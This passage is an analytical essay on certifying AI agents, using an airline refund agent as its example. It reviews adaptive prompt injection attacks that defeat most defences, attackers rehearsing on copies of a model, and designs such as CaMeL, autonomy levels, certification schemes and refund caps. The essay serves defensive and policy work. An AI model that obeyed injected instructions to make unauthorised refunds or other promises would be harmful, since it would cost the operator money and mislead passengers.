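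A certifier who had used only the weaker attackers would have seen no failures in 100 scenarios and, by the rule of three, put the failure rate below 3 per cent. The calculation would have been correct for those attackers, but the failure rate against a stronger one that already existed was 13 per cent. A reactor's protection software doesn't have this problem, because the demands on it don't get harder each time a company releases a better model.

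Published defences have often looked strong until someone seriously tried to break them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences with attacks adapted to each one. Kurakin and colleagues summarise that the attackers' success rate rose from nearly zero to over 90 per cent. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against each of two defences that work by arranging the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.

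*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap between the success rates of fixed and adaptive attacks on a small open model with various defences. The best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8 per cent. Some defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones, so a certifier can't use the fixed test even to rank the defences.

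*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences. The attacker tried to make a model reveal secrets in its instructions, and learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in ordinary code held. It checked each reply before the user saw it, and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter can work when the developer knows in advance what to block. The airline could use one to block a password, but it couldn't list every promise the agent shouldn't make.

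### Attacks on cars, ships and aircraft

Attackers can fool physical machines too. In 2018 Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. An image classifier misclassified it as a speed limit sign in 84.8 per cent of the frames. The classifier was a research program, and a production car might also have a map showing the junction. In 2013 a team from the University of Texas at Austin, with the owner's permission, used false satellite signals to steer a large yacht off course without setting off its alarms.

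These attacks usually need someone at the scene. The stickers affect only traffic that passes that sign, and the Texas team carried its transmitter aboard the yacht. A powerful transmitter can reach much further, and false signals near war zones have misled many airliners at once. But even a powerful transmitter covers only one region, and the authorities can trace it.

Remote attacks on vehicles are the closest parallel to prompt injection. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the mobile network, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. That flaw had a specific cause in the software, so the company could repair it and check the repair. A developer can train a model to resist known prompt injection attacks, but can't trace its vulnerability to other attacks to a specific line of code.

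Attacking with text also costs much less than attacking with stickers or transmitters. An attacker can practise in private on a rented copy of the same model, or have other AI systems do it, and then send the attack anywhere for almost nothing. Anthropic notes that one passage on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker choosing a target. If the airline runs thousands of copies of its agent, an attack that works on one will probably work on many of the others.

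So the premise that hazards don't adapt is only approximately true for physical machines, and it is false for agents that read strangers' text. This division doesn't exactly match the one between machines and software. A robot that runs on a general language model and reads labels and notices as it works could take instructions from them. An outsider has very little influence over what a software agent reads if its only inputs are numbers from the airline's own sensors.

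### Naming the attacker in the certificate

Security certifiers have dealt with adaptive opponents for decades. They state how strong an attacker a product should withstand, without promising that it is unbreakable. For example, the testing company UL rates a safe TL-15 if its door resists skilled people with common tools for 15 minutes of working time. Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, grades attackers from "basic" to "high", based on evaluators' estimates of the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack would take. Banking smart cards often have to withstand attackers of the highest grade.

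An agent's certificate could specify an attacker in the same way, by stating the number of attempts, the attacking model and the safeguards in place. Improvements in the agent would then be measured by how much more effort an attack takes. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections, up from 96.23 per cent. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 attempts for an even chance of success at the old rate and about 330 at the new one.

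Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so the airline can also limit the number of attempts, for example by locking an account after three suspicious requests. David C recommends logging failed tool calls for the same reason. These measures help least against someone who has practised elsewhere and needs only one attempt.

However, a rating for a safe means more than the same rating would mean for an agent. A burglar who defeats one TL-15 safe has to spend another 15 minutes on the next. An attacker who finds a text that works after 320 attempts may need only one attempt at every other airline with the same agent. The certifier would have to treat those 320 attempts as the effort needed to attack all of them. The rating would also go out of date quickly. Attackers can use each new model, so the certifier would need to repeat the test with the newest one even if the airline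 had changed nothing.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Another approach is to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the attacker can gain from them. David C advises designers to rely on safeguards outside the model that restrict its actions, and repeats a rule from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have no more rights than that person has.

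For the airline, this means that an agent talking to a passenger can do only what she could do herself on the airline's website. The code that guards the refund tool enforces this limit for refunds, even if she completely deceives the model.

The rule becomes very restrictive once the agent reads the hotel's page. The hotel has no right to change anyone's flight, so the agent would lose its booking tool as soon as it opened the attachment, and the passenger's reasonable request would fail. The Record reports that the person who proposed the rule admitted it would "massively limit" what agents can do.

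Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), offer a less drastic design called CaMeL. It would handle the passenger's request in these steps:

1. A planning model reads only her message, never the attachment. It writes a short program: find the last day of the hotel stay, look up her booking, and move the flight to that day.
2. Another model reads the attachment and returns the date. It has no tools.
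3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from, so it knows that the date came from the hotel's page.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks a written policy. The policy might allow a date from an attachment only after the passenger confirms it.

The line about breakfast can't add a step, because the planning model never receives it and the model that processes it can't call any tools. Engineers can inspect the software that runs the program and enforces the policy. If that software and the policy are correct, the guarantee holds even against a more persuasive attacker or a stronger attacking model.

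The protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email, banking and travel, an agent with CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. This loss seems modest for an airline that can pass the requests its agent can't complete to staff.

The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and where information may go, but it doesn't cover whether the information is true. The hotel's page could still contain a false date, and the agent would move the flight to the wrong day if the policy allowed it and the passenger didn't notice. Somebody also has to write the policies, and if the policies require confirmation too often, people will start approving requests without reading them.

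CaMeL also treats the user as trustworthy, which fits the office assistant better than the airline. The airline's passenger may be the attacker, so its refund tool still needs its own checks. But a worker who types "deal with whatever has come in this morning" is asking the office assistant to take instructions from other people's emails, and the planning model can't write the program because it isn't allowed to read those emails.

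## What could a certificate for an agent cover?

Even if the airline has restricted its refund tool and limited what a deceived agent can do, it still has to convince passengers, an insurer or a regulator that these measures work. A certificate from an outside body could help, but only for what that body has examined. The most developed proposal is to certify the agent's autonomy level.

### A ceiling on independence

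*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. The paper names each of its five levels after the user's role. Its running example is an agent asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
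| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can edit the plan or take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's views, and the user can pause it |
| L4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is blocked, for example by a login page, or needs consent for an important step |
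| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its log or switch it off |

The model, tools and computer are the same in every row. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, which a developer can make separately from how capable the agent is. An "autonomy certificate" would record that decision, and an outside body would check it in roughly these steps:

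1. The developer gives the outside body a working agent on a private system, along with an "autonomy case". This resembles a safety case, but it argues that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher.
2. The body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, runs its own private tests.
3. If the results support the case, it issues a certificate for the highest level at which the agent may operate with its particular model, prompts, tools and environment. If they don't, the developer revises the agent or the case.
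4. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's data, where other developers and agents can read it.
5. When the tools or environment change, the developer has to apply again, perhaps by a faster route if the change is small.

Step 5 is needed because a new tool can change when the agent should ask for approval. An agent that gains the ability to edit a database, for example, faces new situations where it should ask.

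Feng and colleagues' scale fits the office assistant better than the airline agent. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which for the airline is the passenger, but airline staff approve refunds. If staff approval counts, an agent that needs it for every refund is at L4 on this scale but at A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. A certificate would have to name the scale and specify whose approval counts.

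### Measuring the level

Ordinary benchmarks measure how many tasks an agent completes, not how much it involves its user. Feng and colleagues therefore sketch an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI system stands by to help. The tester picks a pass mark, such as 90 per cent of tasks completed correctly, and first runs the agent with no help. If the agent reaches the pass mark, it is L5. If it doesn't, the helper approves or rejects its actions, as an L4 user would, then gives advice, as an L3 user would, and so on until the agent passes. The tester assigns the level from a log of the help given. Since an L1 agent would need five rounds, the tester can save time by starting at the level that seems most likely.

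The grade depends heavily on the pass mark, T. GPT-5.5 completed 79.5 per cent of the simulated airline tasks without help in Princeton's tests, so it would be L5 with a pass mark of 75 per cent and a lower level with a pass mark of 90 per cent. The grade therefore depends partly on capability, although it was meant to be separate from it.

A worse problem for a certifier is that the procedure finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, while the certificate is supposed to limit how far the agent can go without help. A reliable agent whose software pauses for approval before every refund can't finish without an approver, so it fails the first round, passes the second and correctly receives L4. An unreliable agent with no pause fails the first round because it makes mistakes, and could pass the second because the helper vetoes them. It would also receive L4, but in service nothing would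 stop it from paying refunds without approval.

So the certifier also has to check whether the scaffold enforces the pause or the agent has only been told to ask. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are important enough to need approval.

### Why a low level may not be safer

Even a perfectly enforced level guarantees only a limit on an agent's independence, which may be a poor guide to how dangerous the agent is. Feng and colleagues give the example of some AI companies' safety frameworks, which treat the ability to earn money autonomously as a warning sign. Under such a framework, an L5 agent that earns revenue alone looks more dangerous than an L4 agent that fails to, but the two carry similar risks if the L4 agent would succeed as soon as its user clicked "approve".

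The same is true of refunds. If the agent proposes a wrong refund with probability p and the approver catches a fraction c of them, wrong refunds go through at a rate of

p × (1 − c)

If p is one in 1,000, an approver who catches 90 per cent reduces the rate to one in 10,000. An approver who approves almost everything and catches only 5 per cent reduces it to 9.5 in 10,000, which is hardly better than having no approver. The agent is at L4 in both cases. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping as an open problem. A certifier would have to measure c with the airline's own staff and workload.

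"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" suggests that an autonomy case could form part of a safety case, for instance by showing that an agent will consult its user before a risky step. It doesn't present the certificate itself as proof of safety. It also says certificates should help developers combine agents, since a group of only L1 agents would just wait for instructions.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) treats an agent's level as one input among many. The framework is for companies that assess their own agents. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including how many people a mistake could affect and whether someone could reverse it. Any score of 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, so that low scores elsewhere can't offset one serious danger. An L5 agent is also placed in that tier automatically, while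 L3 and L4 matter only in borderline cases.

The airline agent would probably score 3 for authority to execute transactions and 3 for dealing with the public. Those scores would make it high-risk at any of the five levels, even with an approver added. This seems too blunt if the approver is good, but it avoids treating a low level as a safety rating. The automatic rule for L5 is harder to defend, because the revenue example shows that an L4 agent may be just as dangerous.

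### Certifying a named task

A certificate can describe an agent more specifically than a level does. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it might cover which tools an agent can access, how it handles sensitive information, what it is capable of and how much autonomy its user has authorised. The paper adds that a certificate should contain only claims that somebody can establish. An engineer can establish which tools an agent can access, for example, but nobody can yet show that it will never break a safety rule.

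Tuan and Sanyal attach a certificate to the operational envelope they define for company agents. The certificate contains the envelope, the test scenarios, every result, a verdict, a date and a digital signature. The signature covers the code, the model version and the description of the industry's rules used to write the tests, so a change to any of them invalidates the certificate. The certificate also expires after a set time and can't be transferred to another agent. Agents with more autonomy are tested on more scenarios and need a higher score to pass.

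In Tuan and Sanyal's implementation, an agent that passes 95 per cent of the scenarios can go into service. One that passes between 80 and 95 per cent needs a senior person's approval, and the software blocks any agent that scores below 80 per cent. These thresholds look too low for an agent that handles money. If the scenarios matched real use, an agent that failed one in 20 would fail 1,000 times a day at the airline's limit of 20,000 tasks. The scenarios are meant to be harder than real use, so the agent may fail less often in service, but a single pass rate still counts a badly worded answer the same as an illegal payment. Tuan and Sanyal tested their method of writing scenarios, but have not shown that certified agents behave better in service.

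Supervision of a narrow task could also loosen in stages. Suppose a regulator lets an AI system prescribe for acne without a doctor's visit, on condition that a doctor checks its work as follows:

| Patients | Doctor's part |
| --- | --- |
| Up to the 100th | Approves every prescription |
| From there to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The system could choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This restriction would be important because the doctor would always check the same kind of decision and a wrong choice could do only limited harm. The system would become more autonomous at each stage, but its task would never widen. It would also gather evidence from real patients while a doctor could still stop a mistake.

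But there wouldn't be much of that evidence. If the first 100 patients each received one prescription and the doctor found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent by the rule of three. After 500 patients without an error, it could still be 0.6 per cent. That may be good enough for acne cream, but it wouldn't justify moving on to stronger drugs or show how well the system treats other conditions.

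### Schemes already in use

Industry has moved faster than governments. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) had launched with $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements, according to ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate. Auditors accredited by AIUC, including the British Standards Institution (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), examine a company's controls. AIUC itself attacks the agent in technical tests and issues the certificate.

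AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, gives the example of an agent making an unauthorised refund. The company being certified shows the settings that restrict the agent's payment tools, the transaction limits and the records of tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval is optional. AIUC chooses which controls to check based on the agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment, not its autonomy level, so a refund agent could presumably qualify with or without a human approver.

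AIUC distinguishes certification, which shows that a system meets stated criteria, from showing that the controls work in a particular deployment. Neither guarantees safety. If the airline bought a certified agent and connected it to its own booking system, it would still have to assess the combination.

The scheme's structure still raises doubts. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that goes with them. The company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent and tools to include. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents. That gives them a real incentive to be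 careful, but only about harms that the policies cover. AIUC also retests agents every quarter between annual audits, and Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest results.

Public bodies have mostly worked on other parts of the problem. In February 2026, NIST began an Agent Standards Initiative that targets identity, security and interoperability, according to Tuan and Sanyal. All three matter at any autonomy level. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework calls for more oversight where the risk is greater, and Tuan and Sanyal designed their own autonomy levels to mirror it.

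The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk and use, not by autonomy. Reed and colleagues explain that developers of high-risk systems can follow European standards, once these exist, and the law will presume that their systems comply. Otherwise they can submit the system for conformity testing. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, but they can't describe the risks for every business that will use the model. Reed and colleagues worry that the Act encourages box-ticking. An official can easily verify that a test took place, but whether the test makes anyone safer depends on how well the regulator predicted what could go wrong.

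### Why the law treats cars differently

The British approach to self-driving vehicles concentrates on testing and certification before use. Reed and colleagues point out that such regulation is hard to generalise because it is specific to one activity. Parliament could require a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver because everyone knows what the car is for. An agent is a general-purpose technology that companies adapt to many activities.

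Regulators of banks or online platforms therefore tend to hold the company responsible for what it does with an agent. But the company may neither know the model's weaknesses nor be able to correct them. Reed and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Regulators should reach the suppliers too. They can do this through contracts, as British financial rules already do for outsourced computing, where a supplier must disclose changes that could affect its service and give the regulator access. They can also supervise the most important suppliers directly.
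- Where the law requires something as vague as "reasonable care", an agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Regulators could raise the standard later as measurements improve.
- Supervisors should watch agents while they operate, with access to live logs and perhaps the power to suspend them. Reed and colleagues expect that other AI systems will have to do most of this work.

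None of these remedies is a certificate or an autonomy level. The case against certification is strongest for the office assistant, which has no fixed activity to test. It is weaker for the airline agent, because a regulator could examine one adapted system with three tasks before passengers used it, though the airline would still need the supplier's cooperation.

The human standard also has a weakness, because copies of an agent can fail together. Reed and colleagues compare the risk of a rogue agent with that of a rogue employee, which companies already accept. But an agent that matches the staff's average error rate may still need a limit on how badly it can fail in a single day.

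### A certificate for the airline agent

The certificate below combines these ideas, and its numbers are illustrative. Its refund limit is lower than the $500 used earlier because no one approves the refunds.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Holder | The airline, which is responsible for every copy |
| Tasks | Show, move or refund a logged-in customer's own booking, more than 24 hours before departure |
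| Tools | Read, change and refund bookings; no browser or terminal, and no ability to start other agents |
| Version | One named model, with a digital fingerprint of the prompt, scaffold and tools |
| Autonomy | Acts alone on the three tasks and passes everything else to staff |
| Refund limits | 200 euros per refund, to the original card; 20,000 euros per day across all copies |
| Volume | Up to 20,000 tasks per day |
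| Evidence | 3 million simulated tasks, 3,000 requests outside the domain, and attacks by a named model with 320 attempts per scenario |
| Monitoring | A log of every tool call; staff check 200 random conversations a week and report errors to the certifier |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if the model, prompt or tools change, except to tighten a limit |
| Withdrawal | The airline turns off the refund tool if a payment breaks a limit or staff find more than two serious errors in a week; the certifier can order the same |

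The autonomy level takes up one row out of eleven, and it would mean little without the tasks and tools above it.

Reed and colleagues describe a perverse incentive for companies not to watch their agents closely. Close monitoring produces evidence that a regulator could use against a company, so it may prefer to barely look and plead ignorance. A certificate that makes monitoring compulsory removes that option. But staff who check 200 conversations a week will catch rare errors slowly. If the agent makes a serious error in one conversation per 1,000, they will see one about every five weeks.

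### What the refund cap guarantees

The daily cap is the strongest promise in the certificate, because it doesn't depend on the agent's failure rate. The refund tool keeps a running total S of all refunds paid that day by every copy. It pays a new refund r only if

r ≤ 200 and S + r ≤ 20,000

S can therefore never exceed 20,000 euros. Wrong refunds are only part of S, so they can't exceed 20,000 euros either.

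Suppose 1,000 people ask for undeserved refunds of 200 euros on the same day, and the agent agrees to a share p of them. Without the cap, the airline would lose 200,000 × p euros. If p is 1 per cent, the loss is 2,000 euros and the cap makes no difference. If p is 10 per cent, the loss equals the cap of 20,000 euros. If an attacker has found a wording that always works, p is 100 per cent and the loss would be 200,000 euros, but the tool stops issuing refunds at 20,000. The same limit holds if a storm makes every copy fail together or the developer replaces the model without announcing it.

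The cap holds only if the code is correct. If each of 1,000 copies kept its own total, the real cap would be 20 million euros. Two copies might also check a shared total of 19,800 euros at the same moment and each pay 200, so the tool has to reserve the money before it pays. If the total resets at midnight, an attacker could take 20,000 euros just before and 20,000 just after. Counting payments over the previous 24 hours instead of the calendar day prevents this.

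The cap limits only the loss per day. If nobody notices a fault for ten days, the airline can lose 200,000 euros, so the certificate should also require monitoring. Fifty airlines with the same certificate could together lose a million euros a day.

Other harms remain uncovered:

- The agent may move a passenger to the wrong flight. The airline could limit the number of changes per day and hold the old seat for a while, but a passenger who misses a funeral has suffered something that no refund repairs.
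- It may tell a passenger something that the airline then has to honour, as in the Air Canada case.
- It may reveal personal details. A tool that returns only the logged-in customer's bookings limits this, unless someone has stolen her login.
- It may refuse a refund that the airline owes. The cap can make this worse. A hundred undeserved refunds of 200 euros use up the whole day's allowance, and honest passengers then have to wait for staff.

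A larger cap would shorten waits but increase the possible losses. The airline can decide how to balance the two without knowing p, which it can't do for the harms on this list.

### Certificates that nobody checks

The more privileges a certificate brings, the more reason developers have to obtain it, honestly or not. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose that online platforms should lose the right to refuse a user's agent merely because it is automated, provided that the agent is certified. To qualify, an agent would need the user's revocable permission, and it would have to respect limits on its activity and leave an auditable record. This would help the office assistant, which websites might otherwise block. But if certification gave agents access to every major website, a developer with an unsafe agent would have a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

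This has happened with privacy seals. TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, certified that websites met standards for protecting customers' data and promised to review each one every year. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that it skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The final order required TRUSTe to pay $200,000 (FTC, 2015), less than $200 for each review it allegedly skipped. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

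The seal may even have misled customers. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. A dubious shop gains much more from a seal than a well-known one does, so if the checks are weak, dubious shops are the most eager to apply, which economists call adverse selection.

Chan and colleagues recommend oversight of certifiers and openness about how they work. A certifier of agents could publish the date and result of each retest, the number of applicants it has rejected and the certificates it has withdrawn. A visitor to a website with TRUSTe's seal couldn't easily find out that the yearly review hadn't taken place. The airline's refund limit is much easier to verify, because an inspector can ask the tool for 201 euros and see whether it pays.
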